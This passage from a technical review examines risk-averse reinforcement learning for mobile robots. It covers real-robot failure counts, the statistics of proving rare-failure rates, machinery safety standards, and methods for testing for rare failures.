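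An agent in this task could also avoid the destination deliberately. With the discount factor of 0.85, wandering forever loses 1/(1 − 0.85) ≈ 6.7 points, and any run that ends in a fall loses more. If every route to the destination carried some risk of falling, the best policy for a sufficiently cautious agent would be never to arrive. An engineer can tell the two cases apart by checking the value estimates for extreme numbers.

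Robots in crowds can also stop because their collision-avoidance software finds that every possible velocity may lead to a collision. *Frozone* (2020) describes this as the freezing-robot problem, in which the robot halts or oscillates. *Getting Robots Unfrozen and Unlost in Dense Pedestrian Crowds* (2018) identifies one cause as overly conservative predictions, which together block every path through the crowd. Even perfect predictions of where each person will walk don't solve the problem if the software doesn't account for people making room for the robot. *L2B* (2020) makes use of this behavior by letting the robot address the people around it to clear a path. Changes like this can improve both safety and speed, which adjusting the risk level often can't do.

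Learned policies can freeze too, and Zhang, Xu and Aggarwal (2026) warn in *Don't Freeze, Don't Crash* that large collision penalties can encourage this. They trained a policy for a 3 m × 3 m arena and tested it with up to 21 pedestrians. The robot reached its goal in more than 99% of episodes, but in only 86% without a collision. So in about 13% of episodes it arrived after hitting someone, which the arrival rate alone would not show.

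A robot can also be too reluctant to stop. Malmir, Rahmati and colleagues (2026), in *TASC*, trained a service robot that ran out of time in fewer than 0.5% of 30,000 simulated episodes. It hit a pedestrian in 4.5% of episodes with five pedestrians in the room, and in 17.4% with ten. The final reward is +50 for arriving and −50 for a collision or a timeout. Apart from smaller rewards along the way, a robot that would otherwise run out of time loses no reward by pushing through the crowd, and it might still arrive. A risk measure can't correct this, because a collision and a timeout count as the same loss.

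Reports on safety therefore need to include task completion. *HiCrowd* (2026) lists the success, collision and timeout rates, along with the share of time steps in which the robot's speed drops to zero. A policy that refuses its task has a low collision rate, but its high timeout rate shows that it isn't completing the task.

### Who sets the risk level

The right amount of caution depends on where the robot is. NAVER LABS wants a robot to be very careful around small children and as efficient as possible in the parts of a warehouse where only robots work. Training a separate policy for each place would be slow, so Choi and colleagues made the risk level an input to a single policy.

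At the start of each training episode, RC-DSAC draws a random risk level and supplies it to both the actor and the critic. The better of its two versions also draws a new level whenever it reuses a recorded step, so one step can help train the policy for many risk levels. After training, the user can adjust the robot's behaviour by changing the risk level. Averaged over four settings with 18 distance readings, this version had 0.26 collisions per episode, compared with 0.68 for separately trained DSAC policies.

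Choi and colleagues also drove a real robot along a 53.7-metre office course, once in each direction for each setting. SAC had five collisions, and RC-DSAC had at most one at any setting. DSAC with CVaR at 0.25 had none but took 269 seconds, because it wavered from side to side in front of obstacles. DSAC at 0.75 also had none and took 218 seconds, so the extra caution at 0.25 slowed the robot without reducing collisions. Two runs per setting are far too few to estimate a collision rate.

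Software can also set the level while the robot moves. Zhang, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *Preference-Augmented Distributional Reinforcement Learning for Risk-Sensitive Navigation*, compared several ways of doing this on a simulated boat that has to avoid obstacles in water with invisible whirlpools. One rule makes the boat more cautious as it gets closer to an obstacle. Another adjusts the caution according to how widely the worst predicted returns vary. Their own method doesn't choose a CVaR level at all. For each action, the critic predicts K quantiles of the return, z₁ to z_K, and the method computes

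score = min Σ wₖ × zₖ, with Σ wₖ × log(K × wₖ) ≤ ρ

The weights wₖ add up to 1, and ρ limits how far they can differ from equal weights. The boat takes the action with the best score under the worst permitted weights. These weights grow exponentially as the predicted return falls, as they do in the entropic measure, but rescaling the rewards doesn't change the ranking of the actions.

For small ρ, the score is approximately the mean minus √(2ρ) standard deviations. The boat used ρ = 0.005, which subtracts only a tenth of a standard deviation, so the method is nearly risk-neutral. The table shows the results in the hardest version of the task, all with the same training method:

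| How the boat sets its caution | Success | Collision or leaving the area |
|---|---|---|
| CVaR fixed at 0.25 | 8.7% | 90.7% |
| CVaR fixed at 0.5 | 82.7% | 17.3% |
| Risk-neutral | 82.7% | 18.0% |
| Distance to the nearest obstacle | 80.0% | 20.0% |
| Spread of the worst predicted returns | 72.0% | 26.7% |
| Worst permitted weights | 86.7% | 13.3% |

The last method's lead is too small to rely on with 150 test layouts. The more informative result is in the first row, where the most cautious setting failed ten times out of eleven. The cautious boat may have hesitated while the currents carried it away, since its few successful trips in the medium version of the task took an average of 98 seconds, compared with 35 for the risk-neutral boat. The critic had also learned from mostly risk-neutral driving, so its predictions were a poor guide for a boat that stayed this cautious at every later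 step.

Zhang, Chang and colleagues argue that rules based on sensor readings work poorly when the sensors miss the hazard, as they do with the whirlpools. Such rules can still reduce collisions in other settings. In tests on a simulated indoor drone, 5.2% of flights ended in a collision with the distance rule, compared with 7.0% with the worst permitted weights. But the distance rule also succeeded less often, in 75.7% of flights compared with 84.3%, and about 19% of its flights ended with neither a success nor a collision, compared with about 9%. Choosing between the two rules therefore means deciding whether preventing about two collisions per hundred flights is worth about ten more unfinished flights.

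## What tests on real robots have shown

Except for one office robot, all the robots in the preceding tests were simulated. Physical tests are fewer and much smaller, and researchers count failures at different times. When a robot learns on hardware, failures counted during training show how many accidents the learning causes. When a robot learns in simulation, researchers count its physical failures afterwards, which shows how often the finished policy fails. A method can do well on one count but not the other.

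### RACER: a car that learns by driving

In *RACER*, Stachowicz and Levine (2024) trained a one-tenth-scale remote-controlled car to drive around an outdoor course as fast as possible. The car learned from its own driving, without first training in a simulator. Its reward was its speed towards the next checkpoint. Collisions and rollovers counted as failures, and a person might have to step in after one.

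At the start of training, the main danger comes from epistemic uncertainty, because the agent doesn't yet know which turns will roll the car. RACER therefore separately trains several distributional critics, called an ensemble. As with the five networks in 1R2R, the critics' predictions differ most in unfamiliar situations. Zhang, Cheung and colleagues had already used such differences in *Cautious Adaptation For Reinforcement Learning in Safety-Critical Settings* (2020). They trained an ensemble in varied simulators, then moved the agent to an unfamiliar setting and scored each plan by the worst half of its predicted outcomes. All four of their test settings were simulated, whereas RACER applied the idea to a physical car.

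Suppose five critics each predict a single return, with no spread, for a fast turn. Four predict 100, and the fifth predicts a rollover with a return of −100. Each critic's CVaR equals its prediction, so the average CVaR is 60. RACER instead pools the predictions into one distribution with a 20% chance of −100. The worst tenth of that distribution consists entirely of rollovers, so the pooled CVaR at α = 0.1 is −100. Stachowicz and Levine show a simulated rollover in which only one critic predicted the danger. The average prediction stayed high, but the pooled CVaR fell immediately.

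Pooling provably never raises CVaR above the critics' average, and lowers it by at most the average distance between each critic's tail and the pooled tail. But it doesn't always lower CVaR when critics disagree. Suppose two critics both put the better half of outcomes at 100, while one puts the worse half at 50 and the other at −50. At α = 0.5, the average of their separate CVaRs is zero, and so is the pooled CVaR. Pooling also merges the two kinds of uncertainty, so one critic in five that predicts a certain rollover has the same effect as five critics that agree on a 20% chance.

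RACER's other safeguard is a speed limit that rises during training. The policy requests a speed, and a smooth function squeezes it into the permitted range:

permitted speed = μ + η × tanh((requested speed − μ) / η)

Here μ is the middle of the range and η is half its width. If the range is 0 to 2 m/s, a request for 3 m/s becomes 1.96 m/s. Once the upper limit reaches 4 m/s, the same request becomes 2.92 m/s. The algorithm moves the limit in whichever direction improves the pooled CVaR. The critics have little data on speeds above the limit, and an extra training term keeps their predictions there spread out. The limit therefore rises only as their predictions for speeds near it become less spread out.

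This works because slow driving is fairly safe. Stachowicz and Levine acknowledge that some tasks have no such safe range of actions. Walking on two legs might be one of them, because a robot can fall over at any speed.

### Failures while the car was learning

In simulation, Stachowicz and Levine trained each method five times for 250,000 steps, on flat and on bumpy ground. A rollover ended the episode, with no penalty beyond the lost reward.

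| Method | Rollovers in training, flat / bumpy | Final speed in m/s, flat / bumpy |
|---|---|---|
| SAC, risk-neutral | 287 / 363 | 5.87 / 4.23 |
| SAC with a limit on failures | 273 / 315 | 5.93 / 4.24 |
| Worst-Case Soft Actor Critic | 253 / 445 | 2.33 / 3.85 |
| RACER | 69 / 100 | 6.81 / 4.59 |
| RACER without the epistemic part | 122 / 165 | 6.10 / 4.60 |
| RACER without the rising speed limit | 108 / 152 | 6.92 / 4.67 |

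RACER had about three quarters fewer rollovers than SAC, a difference far larger than the variation between training runs. The ensemble and the speed limit each contributed to this reduction. Worst-Case Soft Actor Critic also optimises CVaR, but it assumes outcomes are normally distributed and did worse than SAC on bumpy ground.

Performance also depended on the risk level, α. At α = 0.1, RACER drove faster and failed far less often than a risk-neutral version of itself, so the improvement didn't come only from a better base algorithm. Stachowicz and Levine suggest that the critics learn more accurately when they have fewer rare, large losses to fit. At α = 0.05 and below, performance dropped sharply. The full method still rolled the car about once every 3,600 steps on flat ground.

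On the real car, SAC had four failures during training and RACER had two. Two of SAC's failures happened above 2 m/s, where a crash could damage the car, and none of RACER's did. RACER also finished with a faster lap, at 5.2 seconds to SAC's 5.9. Stachowicz and Levine write in their introduction that RACER cut failures by more than half, but their table shows exactly half. They don't report how many training runs these counts cover.

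Six failures are too few to separate the methods. If both cars trained for equally long and were equally likely to fail, each failure would belong to RACER with probability one half. The chance that RACER would have two or fewer of the six is

(1 + 6 + 15) / 2⁶ = 22/64 ≈ 34%

If RACER and SAC were equally likely to fail, a result at least this favourable to RACER would appear about a third of the time, and both high-speed failures would be SAC's 25% of the time. A standard 95% interval puts RACER's failure rate between about a twentieth of SAC's and 3.5 times SAC's. At the same two-to-one ratio, there would have to be about 30 failures, 20 by SAC and 10 by RACER, before chance would produce a split at least that lopsided in RACER's favour only one time in 20.

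The difference on the real car is plausibly genuine, but most of the evidence for it comes from simulation. The physical experiment has no version without the speed limit, and the limit alone would tend to move early failures to lower speeds. The experiment also provides no crash rate for the finished policy. Stachowicz and Levine write that their aim "is not to provide a true 'safety constraint'", which they say a full-scale autonomous car would need.

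*Uncertainty-Aware Reinforcement Learning for Collision Avoidance*, a 2017 forerunner of this work, also counted failures during training on a real quadrotor. The agent penalised uncertainty about collisions while it learned to fly past an obstacle.

The 2017 study started with six flights by a human pilot and repeated each experiment five times. To protect the quadrotor, a pilot took over whenever a crash looked imminent, and the algorithm treated each takeover as a collision. With the penalty, the quadrotor had substantially fewer collisions, especially at high speed, but took longer to approach its target speed of 1.6 m/s. Counting takeovers as collisions is sensible, but it makes the result depend partly on the pilot's judgment of when to take over.

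### ANYmal in front of a step

Schneider and colleagues trained a policy for ANYmal in simulation, then counted its failures on the real robot. Like RC-DSAC, the policy takes the level of caution as an input, so an operator can change that level while the robot walks.

On a simulated obstacle course, the robot went safely down stairs with 25 cm steps on every attempt with the cautious setting, but usually fell with the risk-seeking one. When the operator commanded it to cross a 55 cm barrier or step into an 85 cm pit, the robot with the cautious setting stayed where it was.

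Schneider and colleagues also tested whether rescaling the reward would have the same effect. They used PPO, a standard algorithm for training legged robots, with two adjustable rewards:

- The first version multiplied the reward for following the speed command by a factor between 0 and 2. A low factor makes staying upright relatively more important. At zero, the robot learned to stop walking, since moving no longer earned it anything.
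- The second version applied the Wang distortion to the separate reward terms at each step, as if they were possible outcomes. These terms all occur together, so this has little to do with chance.

Both versions changed the robot's behaviour in the expected direction, but they had lower returns than the distributional method. Neither version simply increased the penalty for a fall, so the experiment doesn't show whether a better penalty would have been enough.

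The comparison across risk levels also uses one training run per method. Its confidence bands show variation between the robots' starting positions, not between training runs, so another run could change the ranking. The risk-neutral comparison is more reliable because it uses ten runs per method. In that comparison, the distributional method and ordinary PPO had nearly equal returns of 27.6 and 27.9.

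On hardware, the researchers commanded ANYmal to walk up steps of 27 cm and 41 cm at 1.2 m/s. They made 45 tries and published the results as percentages, which correspond to these counts:

| Setting | 27 cm: refused / failed / climbed | 41 cm: refused / failed / climbed |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 2 / 4 / 2 | 6 / 1 / 0 |
| Risk-neutral | 1 / 6 / 1 | 0 / 7 / 0 |
| Risk-seeking | 0 / 3 / 5 | 0 / 7 / 0 |

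The text gives eight tries per setting on the higher step and seven on the lower, but the percentages fit only if those numbers are swapped. A failure here means the robot didn't get up the step, whether or not it fell.

On the higher step, ANYmal failed once in seven tries with the cautious setting and every time with the risk-neutral one. If the setting had no effect, a difference at least this large favoring the cautious setting would occur about once in 430 comparisons. This is good evidence that caution learned in simulation changes how a real robot behaves. No setting got ANYmal up that step, so refusing to climb was the right choice.

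On the lower step, which was climbable, the risk-seeking setting had the most successes and the fewest failures. The cautious robot failed four of the six times it attempted this step, while the risk-seeking robot failed three times out of eight. That is too few attempts to show that caution made the climbing worse, but there is no sign that it helped. In these hardware tests, caution prevented failures mainly by keeping the robot from attempting the climb. This is useful if an operator can send the robot another way, but much less so if it has to get up the step.

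### The Go2 on a ramp and on grass

Zeng and Dixit trained separate policies for the Unitree Go2 with limits on the CVaR of return, at five levels from 0.05 to 0.75. They also trained an ordinary PPO policy. All the training took place on simulated flat ground. They then tested the policies in eight simulated settings that had not appeared in training, with ten training runs per level:

| Best policy by return | Settings |
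|---|---|
| Smaller α generally better | Drifting velocity readings, delayed motor commands, rough ground, sudden pushes |
| α = 0.25 | Changed friction, outdated sensor readings |
| PPO | Changed motor gain, a 20-degree slope |

According to the paper's abstract, the risk-aware policy has nearly twice the mean and tail performance of the alternatives in unseen environments. In the detailed results, it has that advantage over PPO in two settings, the drifting readings and the delayed commands, at α = 0.05. These tests measure return, so they don't show how many falls the training prevented.

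The hardware trials do record success and failure. Zeng and Dixit took three policies to a real Go2 and tested them on flat ground, on a ramp, and on turf with soft cones hidden underneath. On the turf, a trial succeeded if the robot stayed on its feet and followed commands for 80 seconds. The text gives 15 trials per policy and surface, but no count out of 15 produces the published success rates of 55% and 70%. They fit 20 trials, which would mean the following numbers of failures:

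| Surface | α = 0.05 | α = 0.25 | PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flat ground | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Ramp | 9 | 6 | 14 |
| Turf with hidden cones | 3 | 8 | 9 |

In 40 trials each on the ramp and turf combined, the α = 0.05 policy failed 12 times, the PPO policy 23 times, and the remaining policy 14 times. If the α = 0.05 and PPO policies were equally reliable, the chance of the α = 0.05 policy having at least 11 fewer failures would be about 1%. Of the studies that counted physical failures after training, this one gives the best evidence that a risk-averse policy fails less often than an ordinary one.

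However, the trials probably reused one trained network per level, so they are weak evidence of what another training run would produce. A motion-capture system in the laboratory measured the robot's velocity, which a robot outdoors would have to estimate for itself. At α = 0.05, the robot failed to climb the ramp in 30% of trials, which would account for six of its nine failures there, whereas PPO tended to lose its balance when it made unexpected contact. The cautious α = 0.05 policy may therefore be better at avoiding damage than its failure count suggests, but α = 0.25 would be the better choice if the robot must reach the top of the ramp.

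The robot also took longer on the ramp when it was more cautious, averaging 19 seconds at α = 0.05, 12.5 seconds at α = 0.25 and 7.4 seconds with PPO.

The ramp results show why physical tests are useful. PPO had the best return on the simulated slope, but on the real ramp it had the lowest success rate and earned less reward per second than the policy with α = 0.25. The real ramp also had an edge to step onto and a descent, where PPO tended to lose its balance.

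### A selector that drops the safest policy

No single level was best on every surface, so Zeng and Dixit let the robot choose a policy while it walks. Their selector runs each policy briefly, then repeatedly picks the one with the highest score. The score is the policy's average return so far plus an uncertainty bonus that shrinks as the policy gets more trials. Adding this bonus is a standard way to avoid giving up on a good policy after a few unlucky trials.

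The selector settled on PPO on flat ground and α = 0.25 on the ramp, both within about two minutes. On the turf, it stopped using α = 0.05, even though that setting had the fewest failures there (15%), and split its choices between α = 0.25 (53%) and PPO (47%). At the failure rates from the earlier trials, this mixture would fail about 42% of the time.

Zeng and Dixit acknowledge that the selector doesn't account for the risk of running a policy or favour a safer policy with a lower reward. It also gives a larger bonus to policies with more variable returns, which works against caution. To learn about the riskier policies, the selector has to try them on the real robot. Early in the ramp tests, it chose PPO 54% of the time, although PPO failed on 70% of its ramp trials.

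The short test periods may cause much of the problem. The selector's episodes last ten control steps, or a fifth of a second, and few of them will contain a fall. On the turf, the cautious policy (α = 0.05) scored 1.01 points per second of walking, compared with 1.14 for α = 0.25 and 1.09 for PPO. But it stayed up for an average of 77 seconds, compared with 59 and 64 for the other two. That works out to roughly 78 points per walk for the cautious policy, 67 for α = 0.25 and 70 for PPO. A selector that scored whole walks could therefore have kept the cautious policy even without a separate penalty for falling. Where damage matters, falls should still be counted directly, because a walk with a high total score can end in a damaging fall.

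### Demonstrations without usable failure counts

Other studies have run risk-averse policies on real robots but have not reported comparable failure counts. *Robust Quadrupedal Locomotion via Risk-Averse Policy Learning* describes a controller for Aliengo, a four-legged robot that weighs about 21 kg. In simulation, the robot walked off a 40 cm platform and landed successfully in 92.7% of trials with this controller, compared with 14.4% with ordinary PPO. Raising the platform by just 5 cm cut the controller's success rate to 30.5%. For the real Aliengo, the researchers provide photographs and video of it recovering from pushes and missed steps, but do not report the number of trials or falls.

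The training method includes a rare penalty. If the robot's body rolls more than 1 radian (57 degrees), for example, it has a one in 10,000 chance per step of losing 100 points. The average loss is 0.01 points per step, compared with a reward of up to 5 points for following the speed command. The policy optimises CVaR at α = 0.5, which can at most double the weight of any outcome. This raises the effective penalty to at most 0.02 points, so the rare penalty probably doesn't explain the large improvement in simulation. The distributional critic, or the general emphasis on the worse half of outcomes, may have contributed more.

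The same controller can switch between a cautious and a risk-neutral policy, depending on the gap between the 25% and 75% quantiles of the predicted return. The gap grew when the simulated robot stepped off platforms or crossed obstacles. But like any range between these quantiles, it does not reflect a fall that happens only once in 1,000 episodes.

Robot arms allow more trials, but their failures are milder. In *Quantile QT-Opt for Risk-Aware Vision-Based Robotic Grasping*, Bodnar, Li and colleagues (2019) trained a policy offline on about 560,000 grasping episodes recorded over five months. They then tested it on seven real robots. Each robot tried to pick six objects from a bin, one after another, in five rounds, making 210 attempts in total. This is a large test by the standards of the field, although attempts with the same robots and objects aren't fully independent. With 210 attempts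 each and success rates near 90%, two policies would have to differ by about six percentage points for the difference to be unlikely to be due to chance.

A failure in this test is a missed grasp, and missing a plastic bottle harms nothing. But the study shows how excessive caution arises. A successful grasp earns 1 point, each step carries a penalty of 0.01, and the robot can end an episode at any time. A grasp that fails after 20 steps returns about −0.09 after discounting, while stopping at once loses 0.01 at most. At a CVaR level of 0.25, only the worst quarter of outcomes counts, so a robot with a predicted miss rate above one quarter scores best by not trying. Bodnar and colleagues observed that very conservative policies stopped immediately.

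There is still no evidence from real robots for risk-averse mobile manipulation. Groom and colleagues modelled a Toyota robot and trained a policy with full knowledge of the surroundings. They then trained a second policy to imitate it from depth images, so that the final policy would use only measurements available on the real machine. They tested only in simulation and call hardware validation a critical next step. Overall, the risk-aware policies performed about as well as the risk-neutral ones. Risk aversion had its clearest effect in 800 attempts to pick up a cube near the limit of the arm's reach, where it improved the average return of the worst fifth of attempts. This effect weakened at the most extreme risk settings.

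In the newest navigation work, Zhang and colleagues compared ways to set the level of caution for a boat and an indoor drone. They refer to "vehicle platforms", but these vehicles were simulated too. Their method adds about 12 milliseconds of computation, which they consider fast enough for real-time use.

In *Anticipatory Risk-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Safe Flight Through Dynamic Clutter* (2026), a network predicts where moving obstacles will come closest to a quadrotor, and the policy uses this map of future collisions to steer. The policy transferred from simulation to a real quadrotor without further training. This is a promising way to avoid collisions, but although the policy is called risk-guided, it applies no risk measure to the distribution of returns, so its success isn't evidence for CVaR or the entropic measure.

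### What each study can support

The table also includes the office trials by Choi and colleagues.

| Study | Physical trials | Failures | When counted | What the result can support |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stachowicz and Levine | One small car, unstated number of training runs | RACER 2, SAC 4 | During training | A real car can learn to drive fast this way; the difference in failures could easily be chance |
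| *Uncertainty-Aware Reinforcement Learning for Collision Avoidance* | One quadrotor, five repeats per experiment | Fewer with the uncertainty penalty, counting pilot takeovers | During training | Caution can reduce crashes during learning but slow progress |
| Choi and colleagues | Two office runs per setting | SAC 5 collisions, RC-DSAC at most 1 at any setting | After training | A larger trial would be worthwhile |
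| Schneider and colleagues | 45 tries at two steps | Cautious 5 of 15, neutral 13 of 15, risk-seeking 10 of 15 | After training | Caution makes ANYmal refuse a step it can't climb; no evidence that its attempts are safer |
| Zeng and Dixit | Probably 20 per policy and surface | Ramp and turf: 12 of 40 at α = 0.05, 14 of 40 at α = 0.25, 23 of 40 with PPO | After training | Fewer failures than PPO on two laboratory surfaces |
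| *Robust Quadrupedal Locomotion via Risk-Averse Policy Learning* | Demonstrations on Aliengo | No count | None | The policy can run on a real robot and recover from some disturbances |
| Bodnar and colleagues | 210 grasps on seven robots | Missed grasps | After training | Differences in grasping success, but not in damage or injury |
| *Anticipatory Risk-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Safe Flight Through Dynamic Clutter* | Flights with a real quadrotor | No count in the abstract | None | Collision prediction can transfer to hardware; no test of a risk measure on returns |
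| Groom and colleagues | None | None | None | Behaviour in simulation only |

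## Testing for failures too rare to appear in training

Most hardware tests so far have used at most a few dozen trials per policy. That is enough to notice that a robot falls in a third of its attempts, but catastrophic failures have to be much rarer. To support a claim that a policy avoids them, researchers have to define the failure, state how often it may happen and under what conditions, and run enough trials to rule out a higher rate.

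### How many clean trials a claim needs

Suppose a policy fails with probability p in each trial, and the trials are independent. The chance that n trials in a row go well is (1 − p)ⁿ. The usual standard is to rule out any p for which a clean run would have a chance below 5%. The limit is where

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so n × log(1 − p) = log 0.05 ≈ −3

For small p, log(1 − p) is close to −p, which gives p ≈ 3/n. This result, called the rule of three, means that after n trials without a failure, the failure rate is below about 3/n with 95% confidence. Showing that a robot fails less than once in 1,000 trials therefore takes about 3,000 trials without a failure. One failure in n trials raises the limit to 4.7/n, and two raise it to 6.3/n.

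Zeng and Dixit tested Go2 policies on flat ground, probably in 20 trials each, and none failed. A policy that failed 14% of the time would still have about a 5% chance of completing 20 trials without failing.

Simulated tests often use 20 episodes per evaluation too. The delivery robot that crashes once in 1,000 episodes (policy A) completes 20 episodes without a crash 98% of the time, since 0.999²⁰ ≈ 0.98. With 20 episodes, CVaR at α = 0.1 is the average of only the two worst episodes. The estimate is 100 if there was no crash and −450 if there was one, although the true value is 89. The slow, safe policy B always scores 90, so this test would rank policy A above it 98% of the time.

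Comparing two policies takes even more trials. Detecting a two-to-one difference in failure rate between RACER and SAC would have required about 30 failures in total. If one policy fails once in 1,000 episodes and another once in 2,000, researchers need to run each for about 20,000 episodes to see 30 failures.

Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018), in *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*, give the example of a car company that decides one at-fault accident outweighs the benefits of 100 million miles of faultless driving. They point out that the company would have to test-drive at least 100 million miles. Driving that far without an at-fault accident would give only 63% confidence that the accident rate is low enough, and 95% confidence would take 300 million accident-free miles.

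These figures assume that the trials are independent and take place in the conditions the robot will meet in use. A hundred walks up the same ramp are weaker evidence than one walk up each of a hundred ramps. The count of trials also starts again when engineers retrain the policy, because the old trials tested a different policy.

### What safety engineers ask of machinery

Factories already have numerical targets for rare failures. The international standard ISO 13849-1 defines five performance levels, a to e, for the parts of a machine's control system that protect people. The rates below are from *PL (Performance Level)*, a page by the sensor manufacturer Keyence that uses the standard's 2006 edition. The last column applies the rule of three to the highest rate allowed at each level.

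| Performance level | Dangerous failures per hour | Clean hours needed to show it by testing |
|---|---|---|
| a | 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ | 30,000 |
| b | 3 × 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ | 300,000 |
| c | 10⁻⁶ to 3 × 10⁻⁶ | 1 million |
| d | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ | 3 million |
| e | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ | 30 million |

Three million hours is about 340 years for one machine, so manufacturers calculate the failure rate instead of waiting for failures. They start from how long each component lasts before it fails dangerously. Then they account for backup channels, self-tests that detect faults, and events such as overheating that could disable both channels at once. A single channel that runs for 100 years on average before failing dangerously has about 1.1 dangerous failures per million hours, which falls within level c. For more complicated cases, ISO (2026) provides formulas based on Markov models, which calculate the probability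 that a system is in each of its working or failed states.

The targets apply to individual safety functions, such as stopping a machine when someone enters the danger zone. In the current edition of the standard, ISO (2023) requires designers to determine the level for each function separately. DGUV's *IFA Report 2/2017e* (2017), a guide from Germany's statutory accident insurers, explains that the level depends on whether the injury could be irreversible, whether people are in the danger zone often or for long, and whether they could still get out of the way.

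A learned walking policy doesn't fit this scheme well. DGUV notes in a newer guide that the formulas cover only random failures, such as a worn-out relay. They leave out systematic failures, such as design and software errors, because no general model of these exists and designers are supposed to prevent them. A policy that mishandles wet stairs fails systematically, since every robot running it will tend to make the same mistake on the same stairs.

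Agility Robotics says the safety controller in Digit, its two-legged warehouse robot, provides functions that meet level d. That rating applies to the controller and doesn't measure how often Digit falls. According to Claims Journal's *Agility Unveils Humanoid That Can Work Safely Alongside People* (2026), the company has logged more than 65,000 hours of operation. Even if none of those hours had included a dangerous failure, the record would show only that the failure rate is below 4.6 × 10⁻⁵ per hour, which is within level a. Showing level d for the whole robot this way would take about 46 times as many hours without a dangerous failure.

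Research results are even further away. In the 20-second episodes that Rudin and colleagues used for ANYmal, one failure per 1,000 episodes is one every five and a half hours. The upper limit of level d corresponds to one failure in 180 million episodes. Simulating 4,000 robots at real-time speed for about a month would produce 3 million hours of data, which would be enough to check this rate, but the result would apply only to the simulator.

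DGUV says there are no established international or European rules yet for AI in safety functions. It did not expect the first part of a planned specification, ISO/IEC TS 22440, before the end of 2026. An existing technical report classifies systems partly by how much the AI can affect safety. The least demanding case is when engineers separate the AI from the safety function and monitor it, so that its mistakes can't affect safety. From January 2027, EU law will require an independent body to assess any safety component that uses machine learning to change its own behaviour.

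Separating the policy from the safety function is harder when the robot has to balance. Cutting the power makes many machines safe, but it can make a walking robot fall on someone. Digit's stop function keeps the motors powered until the robot has slowed down, then cuts the power. The engineering association IEEE (2025) points out that most robot standards assume the robot is fixed in place or stable when standing still.

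ISO's planned standard for industrial robots that need active control to stay upright, ISO 25785-1, was still a committee draft in June 2026. According to the original ISO proposal, existing standards were not enough because the one for driverless trucks excludes these robots, the one for industrial robots doesn't deal with the risks of moving around, and the one for service robots doesn't cover industrial sites. The draft covers only workplaces that exclude the public or restrict its access, so it won't apply to a robot in a home. ISO's revised standard for service robots in non-industrial settings (ISO, 2024) was still unpublished in April 2026. China's industry ministry wants at least 100 standards for humanoid robots by 2028, including standards for test methods and safety, according to Xinhua's *China proposes formulating at least 100 key standards for humanoid robots* (2026).

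### Finding failures with fewer trials

CeSoR trains policies in dangerous conditions more often than they occur in use, then weights the results to correct for this. Importance sampling reduces the number of test trials in the same way. Suppose floors are wet on 1% of trips and a robot crashes on one wet trip in ten, so it crashes on one trip in 1,000 overall. A thousand ordinary test trips would include about one crash. If engineers make the floor wet on half of the test trips, they will see about 50. Each of these crashes counts as 0.01/0.5 = 0.02, because wet floors are 50 times as common in the test as in use. The estimated crash rate is

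50 × 0.02 / 1,000 = 0.001

which is correct. Its standard error is about 14% of the true rate, compared with 100% for ordinary testing.

The method can fail if the robot can also crash on dry floors, because each of those crashes has a weight of 0.99/0.5 ≈ 2, about a hundred times the weight of a crash on a wet floor. One such crash in the 1,000 trips would triple the estimate. If none occurs, the estimate will be too low, and testers won't be able to tell from the results.

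In this example, the engineers already know that wet floors are dangerous. Uesato and colleagues instead trained a network to learn which conditions are dangerous from weaker versions of the same agent. Their main test was a simulated humanoid with 21 degrees of freedom that has to stay standing. The fully trained agent fell about once in 110,000 episodes, which is too rarely to learn from, but it had fallen much more often earlier in its training. The method works like this:

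1. During training, record each starting pose, the stage of training and whether the agent fell.
2. Train a network to predict f, the probability of a fall, from the pose and the stage.
3. For the test, draw starting poses at random and keep each one with probability √f. The square root minimises the variance of the final estimate if f is accurate.
4. Run the finished agent from each pose that was kept. Score 1/√f for a fall and 0 otherwise.
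5. Average the scores, then multiply by the average of √f over a large number of random poses. This needs no further simulation.

The last two steps correct the bias from choosing dangerous poses, so the estimate is right on average even if the predictions are poor, as long as f is never zero for a pose from which the agent can fall. To come within a factor of three of the true fall rate with 95% confidence, the method needed 15,000 episodes, compared with 510,000 for random testing.

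Finding one failure is easier than measuring how often failures occur. To find one, Uesato and colleagues drew a batch of starting poses, ran the agent only from the pose with the highest predicted risk, and repeated this until the agent fell. The median search took 33 episodes, compared with 110,000 for random testing. The search took 6 minutes, plus 70 minutes to train the network that predicts risk, while random testing took 77 hours. To have a 95% chance of finding even one fall, random testing would need more episodes than the agent's whole training.

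The method can also help choose between policies. Uesato and colleagues saved 50 versions of the humanoid agent during training. Random testing found no failures in 36 of them, so it couldn't rank those 36. With the guided method, they picked a version that was more than three times as reliable.

The search depends on the weaker versions failing in similar ways to the finished one. A simpler search, which replayed the starting poses that had caused falls in training, found no failures for one of five humanoid agents. If the finished agent has a new kind of failure, the network may rate the poses that trigger it as safe, and the search will mostly skip them. As a precaution, Uesato and colleagues suggest also running random tests, which at most doubles the amount of testing.

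Adaptive stress testing searches for dangerous sequences of events. It trains a second agent, the adversary, to control disturbances such as pushes and sensor errors:

1. At each step, the adversary chooses a disturbance and loses points according to how improbable it is.
2. If the episode ends without a failure, the adversary loses many more points, though fewer if the robot came close to failing.
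3. The adversary trains on these scores until it finds failures that need as little bad luck as possible.
4. Engineers examine the most probable failures and decide what to fix.

Suppose the pushes on a robot follow a bell curve. Four pushes of 1.5 standard deviations are about 33 times as likely as one push of four standard deviations and three of zero. If both sequences make the robot fall, the adversary should learn to use the four smaller pushes. Lee, Kochenderfer and colleagues introduced the method in 2015 and used it to find near mid-air collisions in simulations of ACAS X, an aircraft collision-avoidance system. The method finds examples of failures but doesn't estimate how often they happen, and if a search finds none, that doesn't prove the system is safe.

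In 2026, Ju and colleagues tested their runtime filter, which also learns from the falls of weaker policies, with increasingly strong disturbances. Comparing policies this way takes little effort, but they didn't weight the disturbances by how often a robot would meet them, so the results can't be converted into a failure rate for normal use.

### Extrapolating from near misses

If a robot hasn't failed at all, engineers can try to estimate its failure rate from near misses. Extreme-value theory provides a formula for this. They choose a measurement that shows how close the robot came to failing, such as its largest tilt in each episode, and a high threshold. For many distributions, the amount by which the measurement exceeds the threshold approximately follows

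P(excess > y) = (1 + ξy/s)^(−1/ξ)

where s sets the scale and ξ the shape. A positive ξ means that extreme values are relatively common. At ξ = 0 the formula becomes e^(−y/s), and a negative ξ means that there is a maximum the measurement can't exceed.

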